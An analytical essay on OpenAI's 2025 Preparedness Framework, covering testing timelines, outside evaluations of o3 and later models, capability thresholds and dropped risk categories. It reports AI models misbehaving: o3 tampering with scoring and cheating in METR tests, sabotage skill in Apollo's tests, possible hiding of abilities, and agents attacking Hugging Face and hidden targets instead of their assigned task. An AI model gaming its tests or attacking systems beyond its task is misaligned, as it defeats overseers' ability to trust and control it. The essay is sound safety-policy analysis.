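The 2025 version includes OpenAI's own estimate of the pace, in the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. One way for a model to cross that threshold is to cut the time needed for an advance like the one from o1 to o3 to a fifth of what it took in 2024, for example to "just 4 weeks". That implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024, close to the 19 weeks between the actual releases of o1 and o3. So although OpenAI was launching something every six weeks, the models that most needed careful study arrived months apart.

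### Reasoning models and the compute trigger

OpenAI attributed the faster pace to reasoning models. A developer first trains a large model to predict text, which takes an enormous amount of computation. It can then use reinforcement learning to turn that model into a reasoning model, and repeat this second stage with more or harder problems. OpenAI could therefore improve its models without always needing a major new training run.

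The dates fit this explanation. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 99 days after releasing o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and 15 days after releasing the full o1.

Models that improve this way could fall outside the 2023 rule, which required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's summary from the time, which applied the rule to every doubling "during training runs".

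Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. If OpenAI adds reasoning training to a finished model, and that training uses 10% as much compute as the original training, physical compute rises by a factor of 1.1. For effective compute to double, the efficiency factor would have to rise by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8.

To decide whether a new model needed testing, OpenAI would need to estimate how much computation the old method would have taken to produce an equally capable model. It could only make that estimate by testing the new model, so the rule for when to test would depend on the test's result. The rule also would not count the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer, although this makes them more capable too.

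Training compute was therefore a poor trigger for testing reasoning models, but it was not the only one. OpenAI had also promised to test after a "major algorithmic breakthrough" and, more generally, to catch any non-trivial change in capability. o1 could have qualified on both grounds. OpenAI could have deleted the doubling rule and kept the rest of the promise.

OpenAI tied the automated tests to releases and made only a conditional promise about models still in training. This is an odd response to faster progress, because automated tests are easy to repeat and OpenAI could have promised to run them more often during training.

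OpenAI did more testing than it had promised. In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, it wrote that it had run scalable evaluations throughout the training of both models and again on the versions it planned to launch. But the 2025 framework does not require it to do the same for every later model.

### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) described the eight as OpenAI staff and outside testers.

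OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, but testers had only days to assess o3, according to figures relayed in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, and quoted a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

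Some of the fall in testing time was to be expected. OpenAI had no Preparedness Framework when it tested GPT-4, and a team that already has tests can work faster than one that has to devise them. But some problems take time to find however good the tests are. According to TechBriefly, some concerns about GPT-4 emerged only after two months of testing.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI was testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before it is finished, instead of the version customers would get. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may be true, but an outside tester cannot confirm it without testing the final model too.

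Critics also complained that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to look for dangerous abilities. Such tests need special datasets, further training and outside experts, as The Decoder explained, so they are among the first to be cut back when time is short. Lack of time might be why OpenAI dropped its general promise to run them, although it never gave that reason. OpenAI told the newspaper that no standard procedure for such tests existed, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

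OpenAI defended its speed by citing the efficiency of automated testing. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. When the journalist Garrison Lovely asked about the report on 15 April, a spokesperson referred him to the new framework, said OpenAI's safety practices were still rigorous, and suggested that describing the testing as reduced was unfair.

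Neither answer, as reported, included a number of days, and the new framework set no minimum testing time. The Financial Times's eight anonymous sources may not have known about all of OpenAI's testing. But OpenAI could have corrected them with dates, and it instead gave a general assurance.

### GPT-4o

Before OpenAI had released any reasoning models, testers had already complained about a lack of time. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported on the testing of GPT-4o that spring. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks so that OpenAI could meet a May launch date its leaders had set. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

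OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-4 Omni took one week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one source as saying, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", but a member of its Preparedness team said the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

GPT-4o came out 189 days after GPT-4 Turbo, the previous main release, but the safety team still had little time to test it because they had to finish by a date that leadership had already chosen. Frequent releases could make this problem worse, but they did not cause it.

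The Preparedness team member's remark does support OpenAI's account in one respect, because it shows that at least one person involved in the tests already thought OpenAI needed a different way of running them nine months before the rewrite. Scalable evaluations may well have grown out of that experience. If so, the explanation based on faster releases overlaps with OpenAI's claim to have learned from practice.

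Outside testers also had little time with later models. METR received GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025, and the version it received was again an earlier checkpoint.

### The outside tests of o3

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it also opened the model to researchers who wanted to help with "public safety testing", according to Willison's live notes on the event. It released o3 117 days later, so outsiders could in theory have had almost four months to test it. However, OpenAI kept working on the model during that time, and anyone who started early was not testing the version that customers received.

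OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini as well as the final launch candidates. The American and British governments' AI institutes also had early access. METR, however, evaluated earlier checkpoints of both models over 15 days. OpenAI shared some of its internal test results to help with the evaluation.

That was longer than the week METR had with GPT-4.5, but its test was demanding. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete on its own, measured by how long the task takes a person, and has to check whether apparent successes are real. The results justified further study, since o3 did better than METR had projected from past trends and sometimes tried to cheat.

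According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, METR argued that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model, and that it may be important to test models during development and check whether they are hiding abilities. This would require earlier access, not just an extra week before launch, which makes OpenAI's decision to weaken its promise of tests during training look worse.

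Apollo Research ran three long sabotage tests, in which it told a model to damage another AI system and measured how well the model did. Apollo planned up to five attempts at each test and reported the best score. For some tests it managed only one attempt, and for some involving o3 it got no results, which it attributed to "operational constraints".

When only the best attempt counts, the number of attempts matters a lot. If a model has a 30% chance of performing well on any attempt, testers will miss that ability 70% of the time with one attempt but only 17% of the time with five independent attempts. Apollo therefore described its results as a conservative lower bound on what the models could do.

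"Operational constraints" could mean a lack of time, limited access or technical failures, so these gaps do not prove that OpenAI rushed the launch. The shortage of attempts also did not affect all of Apollo's tests. Apollo ran at least 100 attempts per model on each test of whether models reason their way to deceiving people. Still, OpenAI released o3 while some of the outside sabotage results were missing.

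### Automated tests as an answer or an excuse

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned the new scalable evaluations alongside reports of shorter reviews. The evaluations can be seen as OpenAI's response to faster releases or as its excuse for testing less.

One argument for automated tests is that they can handle more attempts than experts could review. To measure hacking ability, OpenAI gave each model 16 attempts at more than 100 challenges, or over 1,600 attempts. No panel of experts could watch that many for every checkpoint of every model. Automated tests can also use the same questions each time, which makes models easier to compare, and they can begin while a model is still in training. If most of the testing is finished by the time the final version is ready, a few days may be enough to confirm the results.

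The number of days spent testing is also a poor measure of effort. OpenAI's testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get unsafe answers about biology from o3 and o4-mini, which 25 people working full time could do in a week. On this view, Heidecke's claim of a "good balance" is plausible, and the Financial Times compared GPT-4 and o3 by days of testing, a measure that automation had made less useful.

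Automated tests are only proxies for the dangers that OpenAI wants to detect, and some become less informative as models improve. OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that its long-form biology questions were "reaching saturation", meaning that models scored too well for the questions to show much further progress. Its coding interview questions seemed to be saturated already. OpenAI also acknowledged that the coding questions measure about an hour's work, whereas real AI research projects take from a month to more than a year.

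A saturated test still runs quickly, but it cannot show whether a model has crossed a higher threshold. That takes harder tests or slow work by experts, so automated "scalable evaluations" need to be checked against deep dives. OpenAI recognised this when it paired the two, but it made only the automated tests compulsory. The introduction to the 2025 version called the deeper checks "periodic", but OpenAI set no interval and left the SAG to decide when one was needed.

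A committee with plenty of time can use that discretion well, but if leadership has already fixed a launch date, it is easy for the committee to decide that the automated results are enough. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by requiring a deep dive for each new generation of models, or whenever a key test neared saturation. Either rule would have been possible to follow with one generation every 20 weeks.

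The public evidence partly supports each interpretation. OpenAI did need tests it could repeat more often, and the ones it built do things human testers cannot. But the pace of releases is a weak excuse for giving testers less time, since OpenAI controlled that pace and had rushed GPT-4o before releases sped up.

Internal records could show whether automated tests mainly freed experts for harder questions or replaced their work. If the tests freed experts, the hours they spent on each new generation of models should have held steady or risen. A fall would suggest replacement. It would also help to know how often a deep dive overturned an automated result. If that almost never happened, the automated tests would deserve more trust. For checkpoints, OpenAI could publish results from the same tests for both the version outsiders examined and the version it released.

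Launches that OpenAI postponed because testers needed more time would be the most telling evidence, and there is at least one from after the rewrite. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. The company released it in August. However, OpenAI cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so it had a stronger reason to wait than it does with a model on its own servers.

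OpenAI says it has also given outside testers useful kinds of access since then. For GPT-5, these included early checkpoints, selected internal results and versions with fewer safeguards, which let testers see what the model could do when it did not refuse. Such access makes each day of testing more productive, but it does not show whether testers had enough days, or whether OpenAI would have delayed the launch if they had asked for more.

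## Were the models near enough to severe harm to need new rules?

In April 2025, OpenAI forecast that its models would "soon" be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. The forecast held up well. Three months later, OpenAI launched a model that it treated as High in biology because it could no longer rule out the danger. In the April document, OpenAI also expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical in September 2026 under the 2025 version.

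### The warning about biology

In February 2025, OpenAI said in the deep research system card that it expected biological threats to be the first danger, though the framework did not say which would come first. Several of OpenAI's biology tests showed that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". OpenAI repeated the warning in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the day after it published the framework, and said it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

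OpenAI gave this warning two months before the April rewrite, so it did not invent the reason to justify changes it already wanted. The warning named a capability, a threshold and a rough date, so it could have been proved wrong. But it covered only biology. The framework's claim was broader, and OpenAI had much weaker evidence that its models were close to the High threshold in hacking or AI research.

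OpenAI ran four biology tests on o3 and o4-mini. It tested both the versions it planned to launch and "helpful-only" versions, which it had trained to refuse almost nothing.

| Test | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Helpful-only versions of both models scored above 20% on every stage |
| 350 questions on fixing virology experiments, some with images | 40% (average) | Both models beat the baseline, as did the older GPT-4o |
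| 108 questions on errors in laboratory protocols | 42% (median of 19 scientists with PhDs); 54% (their consensus) | Only helpful-only o3 with web access beat the median; no version beat the consensus |
| Questions on tacit knowledge, which people usually gain only by working in the field | 63% (80th percentile of PhD experts); 80% (consensus) | Both models beat 63%; neither beat 80% |

OpenAI concluded that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, but thought the capability might be a sign of future developments.

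None of these tests involved novices, although the High threshold is about what a novice could do. A model may know more laboratory tricks than most PhD biologists and still be little use to someone who can't carry out its instructions. It may also help a novice a lot while scoring below the experts' consensus. A trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without the model would test this more directly, but the card does not report one for these models.

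Similarly, GPT-4o had already beaten the human average on the virology test, and OpenAI had not rated that model High. Beating that average therefore does not show that a newer model has become dangerous.

### Hacking

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice.

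On capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts.

| Level of challenge | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 89% | 80% |
| University | 68% | 55% |
| Professional | 59% | 41% |

These figures measure what an attacker could get from a model by trying repeatedly, not how reliable the model is. A model that solves a challenge one time in ten has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts.

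OpenAI also built a new test, the cyber range, an emulated computer network that a model has to break into from start to finish. The harder of two scenarios imitated a small online shop. Starting with access to one machine, the model had to explore the network, find its weaknesses and steal sensitive data from cloud storage. OpenAI ran 30 trials in each of three settings. In the first, the model got only its goal and a login key. In the second, it also got a rough plan, and in the third, it got part of the code for a solution.

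Both o3 and o4-mini solved the scenario fairly reliably with the code, but neither solved it without the code. Older models sometimes failed even to read the code properly. The easier scenario had two machines and 16 trials per setting, and no model solved it without the code either.

A model with a 10% chance of success would fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, so 30 failures make a success rate much above 10% unlikely but do not rule out a lower one. A low rate might be enough for an attacker who could try hundreds of times. The true rate here was probably very low, however, because OpenAI also tracked intermediate steps and found that unaided models did not get far.

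Pattern Labs, an outside firm that tests AI models for cybersecurity risks, similarly judged that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. It gave o3 and o4-mini 36 challenges. o3 solved 16 of the 19 easy ones and 7 of the 13 medium ones, o4-mini solved 14 and 9, and neither solved any of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs also observed that o3 sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and changed its whole strategy.

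The cyber range results are good evidence that the models could not automate a whole attack. The capture-the-flag results are harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" on the professional challenges, but it did not publish the score it required, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 59% was close.

### AI research

In AI self-improvement, the models were further from High. OpenAI tested how close they were to matching a good research engineer by asking them to reproduce changes its employees had made to its code. For each task, it restored the code to its earlier state, described the change it wanted, and checked the model's version with hidden tests. o3 succeeded on 44% of these tasks and o4-mini on 39%.

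Helpful-only o3 did better on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, at 71%. Its tasks are well specified, and OpenAI noted that they are much simpler than a research assistant's work. On PaperBench, where a model must reproduce 20 published AI papers from scratch, o4-mini scored 24% and o3 18%. The older o1 had scored 23%, so the newer models showed almost no progress on OpenAI's most realistic research test.

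METR's result supports the same conclusion. METR estimated that o3 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The estimate for o4-mini was an hour and a quarter. The o3 figure would have to double almost seven times to reach a working month of about 165 hours, the low end of OpenAI's estimate of how long a real research project takes.

Two findings about o3 were less reassuring. METR detected cheating in about 1% of o3's attempts, and on one task, speeding up a piece of code, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. In Apollo Research's sabotage tests, which measure skill rather than inclination, o3 scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.17 for o4-mini and 0.05 for o3-mini. Neither organisation thought o3 was likely to cause a catastrophe.

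The cheating still matters for the other results, because a model that manipulates its score might also hide what it can do. METR saw no sign of such hiding in o3's output but warned that the output might not reveal it.

### Why the SAG found no High capability

The SAG reviewed OpenAI's results and determined that neither model reached High in any Tracked Category. Such judgements depend largely on elimination. If every model at the High level would pass a certain test, a model that fails it must be below High. Passing proves much less, because a model below High might pass too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* later set out the same logic, stating that some tests can rule out a threshold but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it.

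Ruling out High capability by test failures worked well for AI research and fairly well for hacking, since the models failed the most realistic tests. It worked less well in biology. The models had beaten several baselines and come close to the maximum score on the long-form questions, so the case that they were below High relied heavily on two tests in which they scored below the experts' consensus. That case also assumed that OpenAI had brought out the models' full abilities, although OpenAI described its results as a lower bound on what the models could do.

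Because the models were below High, OpenAI did not need to write a Safeguards Report, and the SAG did not have to decide whether the protections were good enough. The findings on cheating and sabotage did not change this, because OpenAI had classified undermining safeguards and sandbagging as Research Categories. Under the 2025 rules, a safeguards assessment has to consider a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards only if the model is already High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

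But OpenAI had promised to start work on safeguards whenever a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. It did this for biology, deploying a new monitor with o3 and o4-mini. The monitor is a separate AI model that reasons about whether a response is dangerous and can block it.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 309 conversations that its red-teamers had flagged as unsafe. In a simulation, the monitor missed 4 of them and blocked the other 98.7%. With a sample of this size, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.3%. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation did not include attackers who try something new after being blocked, and it relied on human monitoring to catch them.

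The monitor is also evidence that OpenAI believed its own forecast. OpenAI's rules did not require a Safeguards Report, and the company would have had little reason to put an extra check on its new flagship model if it had thought the biological danger was years away.

### How the forecast turned out

| Date | Model | OpenAI's finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High in all three categories | The models failed or fell short on key tests |
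| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Working attacks in OpenAI's tests |

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had prepared for models to reach its High capability level in biology in June 2025 by strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests, working with outside experts and adding security controls. On 17 July 2025, 93 days after the new framework, it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. This was an agentic system, as OpenAI had forecast, and the danger was biological, as it had warned in February.

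But OpenAI had no definite evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice make a weapon. As a precaution, it treated the model as High, and it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI has since said it does this when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

A precautionary rating is weak evidence that a model has become dangerous. OpenAI can become unable to rule out a danger because its models have improved or because its tests have become too easy, and by April 2025 the long-form biology questions were already close to useless for ruling one out. OpenAI would probably have had to treat some model as High soon even if novices were getting little more help than before.

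The difference between a dangerous model and one that OpenAI can't show to be safe matters less for the framework's argument, though. OpenAI argued that it would soon be unable to rely on its models' weaknesses and would need dependable safeguards instead, which applies equally to both kinds of model. On that reading, OpenAI's forecast came true within about three months.

OpenAI could have prepared for dangerous models without rewriting its framework, because the 2023 version already had a High level and required safeguards for models that reached it. But a model could pass the old release test by refusing plainly worded questions, so a rewrite became urgent once OpenAI expected a High model within months. The company had good reason to fix the test before that model arrived.

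The evidence for Astra's rating is much stronger. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

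Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It produced an attack that could run commands on the underlying computer as soon as a file was opened in the browser. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These results demonstrate capability, although Astra had more permissive access in the reported V8 tests than an ordinary customer would get.

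OpenAI still had to judge whether Astra met the Critical threshold. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. OpenAI's summary of Astra's abilities closely follows the wording of the first criterion, but the expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which promotes public oversight of AI, commended OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest but objected that Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI".

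The rating is more credible because it had drawbacks for OpenAI. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It also accepted that restricting the model's hacking abilities would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI reported no comparable step in AI self-improvement. In September 2026 it wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). OpenAI defines Critical in that category as full automation of AI research. OpenAI's account fits the April 2025 test results, in which o3 was further from High in self-improvement than in any other category.

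### The update OpenAI expected before Critical

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "we expect to further update" the framework before any model reached Critical. This was not a firm commitment, but an update was important because OpenAI had not yet set a safeguards standard for Critical models. The 2025 version describes the safeguards and security that a High model needs. For a Critical model, it only requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

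OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to meet legal requirements and left the Preparedness Framework in place. The new document covers more kinds of harm, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI called its approach to manipulation exploratory. It also counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, a threshold far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm.

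The document covers much smaller disasters than before, but OpenAI did not lower the threshold for dangerous capability. It sorted models into three tiers, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical thresholds for biology and hacking almost word for word. A model that was below High in biology in 2025 would therefore still be below the matching tier in 2026.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It called this a preliminary assessment and had not yet classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It formally did so 25 days later. For the High rating, OpenAI had considered it enough that it could not rule out that a model met the threshold.

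In practice, OpenAI applied much stricter rules to Astra in those 25 days. It moved the model's development into isolated environments and paused any work that did not meet the new security requirements. But it was also preparing to sell the model. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available, because he did not think keeping powerful models for "a chosen few" was a good strategy.

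OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August, citing Astra and the Hugging Face incident. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The harm was far below the framework's definition of severe, but the incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's protections. OpenAI said it had mainly monitored training runs and models its staff were using, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

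The 2025 version fit this problem poorly because most of its requirements for High models take effect only at release or large-scale internal use. In the Hugging Face case, the model caused harm while OpenAI was still measuring what it could do. OpenAI later recreated the conditions with hidden targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of tests when it ran without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did.

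OpenAI changed its practice before it changed the framework. It began to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run them. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that, according to Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, researchers could not continue training runs until they met the new requirements. The company said that the rewrite was part of a wider tightening of standards and not only a response to the breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

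The new framework was not ready when OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. OpenAI restated the 2025 thresholds in its announcement and linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to its April 2025 post. It released Astra two days later.

Whether OpenAI followed its own stopping rule depends on when Astra became Critical. By 1 September, when OpenAI made the classification official, it had described the safeguards it thought a Critical model needed and judged that Astra's were sufficient. If the rule applied from that date, OpenAI had already satisfied it. But if the rule applied from 7 August, when OpenAI first could not rule Critical out, the company should have halted all development until it had specified those safeguards. Instead, it paused some training for two weeks and held its largest run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work on Astra throughout.

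OpenAI kept working on new rules after the release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to release. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported that twelve days later OpenAI called on other leading developers to agree on shared capability thresholds and to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. There was still no sign of a third version of the Preparedness Framework.

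## Does a focus on severe harm explain which risks were dropped?

A focus on severe harm explains little of what OpenAI dropped. The threshold for severity barely changed, so OpenAI dropped persuasion because of the new criteria, but it never said which one persuasion fails. Its statements from February 2025 suggest that it did not know how to test properly for the danger. Under the new rules, the lack of a proper test would have justified making persuasion a Research Category, as OpenAI did with nuclear weapons and self-replicating models, but not removing it from the framework.

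### How far the bar moved

In 2023, OpenAI set its bar in a footnote defining catastrophic risk. In 2025, OpenAI set it in a footnote defining severe harm.

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Money | "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" |
| People | "the severe harm or death of many individuals" | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" |
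| Existential risk | Explicitly included | Not mentioned |

For harm to people, OpenAI replaced "many", which could have meant a few hundred, with "thousands". It also replaced "severe harm" with "grave injury", which sounds more physical. Someone who loses their savings or their freedom to a manipulator suffers severe harm, but few people would call that an injury. The new wording therefore covers slightly less of the harm that a risk like persuasion could cause.

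Persuasion could still qualify as a severe risk through economic damage alone. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so a propaganda campaign that led to a bad policy and cost 1% of one year's output would do about $300 billion of damage. Anyone who thought in 2023 that a model might swing a national election had the same reason to call the result severe in 2025.

In 2023, OpenAI thought persuasion could cause severe harm. It wrote that a model rated High for persuasion would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". A model rated Critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which would make it "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". OpenAI did not withdraw these descriptions in 2025.

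The larger change was in the test for listing a risk. In 2023, OpenAI chose its categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, so a category only had to be a step on the way to disaster. In 2025, the capability itself has to create a risk that meets all five criteria. Persuasion fits the 2023 approach better because it rarely kills anyone directly but can help with almost any plan to cause harm.

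### Persuasion and the five criteria

OpenAI wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The table gives the arguments on each criterion. Most are inferences, because OpenAI did not publish its own assessment.

| Criterion | Why persuasion might fail | Why it might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The harm depends on what voters or officials then choose to do | OpenAI described routes to harm in 2023 |
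| Measurable | Tests rate single arguments or short games, not campaigns | Tests in other categories are also only proxies |
| Severe | Few routes lead directly to mass death | One bad national decision could cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Propaganda and fraud are old | Cheap, skilled, one-to-one persuasion of millions is new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Opinions shift slowly and can shift back | Some decisions cannot be reversed once people have made them |

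Persuasion could meet the "net new" criterion even though harmful persuasion existed long before AI. Under OpenAI's definition, an old kind of harm still counts as new if AI makes it possible at a larger scale, for a new kind of actor or at a lower cost. In 2023, OpenAI had made cost central to the persuasion category. It wrote that strong persuasion was rare because it took so much human effort, and that models could make it "nearly zero-cost".

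OpenAI needs this generous reading to include biology. Its High threshold there concerns known biological threats, which experts could already make. The new risk would be that novices could make them too. If that counts as new, making persuasion much cheaper should also count.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought that "instantaneous or irremediable" was the only criterion that could technically exclude persuasion. He objected that persuaded people may not want to undo the harm, and that a Critical model could convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not Critical. OpenAI also applied this criterion more loosely to AI self-improvement, which it kept on the list as a "potentially irremediable" risk. If a potentially irremediable risk qualifies, so should the risk from a model that could persuade almost anyone of anything.

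Persuasion does worst on the remaining criterion, measurability. However, OpenAI created the Research Categories partly for capabilities that "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured". Failing this criterion should therefore have moved persuasion into the Research Categories rather than out of the framework.

### What OpenAI said in February 2025

In its 2023 update for the UK AI Safety Summit, before it published the first framework, OpenAI listed persuasion among the risks it planned to track. The first clear sign of a change of mind is in the deep research system card of 25 February 2025, 49 days before the rewrite, where OpenAI wrote that it was "actively working to reconsider our approach to persuasion".

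The card describes three tests:

- **ChangeMyView.** OpenAI took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters scored replies from models and from Reddit users on a scale of 1 to 5. Deep research, like the other models tested, landed between the 80th and 90th percentile of the human replies.
- **MakeMePay.** The model played a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which played someone who had just received $100. Deep research got a payment 36% of the time.
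- **MakeMeSay.** The model had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word without arousing suspicion. Deep research won 24% of the games, compared with 62% for the smaller o3-mini.

These results are weak evidence of what a model could add to a national influence campaign. A model can write more persuasively than most Reddit users and still be far less persuasive than a country-wide change agent, and two of the tests had no human target. OpenAI acknowledged that real risk also depends on how people personalise content, spread it widely and present it over time. It said the influence operations it had detected often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and that deep research was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion.

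In February, OpenAI complained about its tests for persuasion and said it wanted to "better assess" the risk. It did not suggest that the danger was too minor to track. By April, it had decided to stop assessing models for persuasion before release, as Goldman and Kahn reported. OpenAI has not explained what happened in between. It may have concluded that no pre-release test could capture a danger that depends so heavily on distribution. That would be a respectable reason, but the reasons OpenAI gave were severity and the criteria.

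Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems seemed to be "inching up" on them. Biology is a counterexample, because OpenAI kept that category after saying its models were close to the High threshold. The February results for persuasion are mixed. Deep research did worse than older models in one of the games, and OpenAI saw no model performing far better than people on ChangeMyView, which it defined as scoring above the 95th percentile. But a score between the 80th and 90th percentiles is not far below that mark.

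### Nuclear weapons and self-replicating models

OpenAI gave more specific reasons for moving nuclear weapons and autonomous replication to the Research Categories, and neither reason is about severity.

OpenAI dropped the nuclear weapons risk mainly because it lacked classified information, which had already limited its tests. It also mentioned physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material and specialised equipment. These make it less plausible that a chatbot's advice would be all someone lacked to build a weapon. OpenAI said it would keep training its models to refuse dangerous questions and would consult American national security officials about better assessments. Zvi accepted the removal because he considered biology by far the biggest of the four threats in the old category.

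The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and need no secret bomb design. OpenAI had already tested deep research on 87 expert questions about radiological and nuclear threats, including the theft of medical and industrial radioactive sources, and with web access the model answered 74% correctly. OpenAI still judged, on the unclassified evidence it had, that the model could not meaningfully help anyone build such a weapon. The only separate reasons it gave for demoting radiological threats were that they were probably much less severe than nuclear ones and that its nuclear work would inform its work on them.

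Autonomous replication and adaptation may fit "irremediable" best of all the risks in the 2023 version, since a model that copies itself and resists shutdown is hard to stop. OpenAI moved it because the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature", meaning OpenAI could not yet describe in enough detail how the ability would lead to severe harm. That reason most closely matches the plausibility criterion.

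Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had called replication "a key axis of our model autonomy threat model" and reported tests of it, including a task in which the model had to set up a server running another AI model. Deep research did significantly better than o1 and o3-mini on the simplified versions of these tasks. Setting up a server is still a long way from surviving on the open internet, so OpenAI could fairly call its understanding immature. But progress on the early steps is a good reason to keep testing every release, and OpenAI promised only periodic reviews of its Research Categories.

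Zvi objected strongly to this demotion. He thought autonomy was emerging fast, and pointed to RepliBench, a new set of replication tests whose results that week suggested that models were getting close to being able to replicate themselves. He objected more fundamentally to OpenAI defending only against dangers it could specify in advance. He thought this approach was bound to fail against a system that might find a way to cause harm that nobody had considered.

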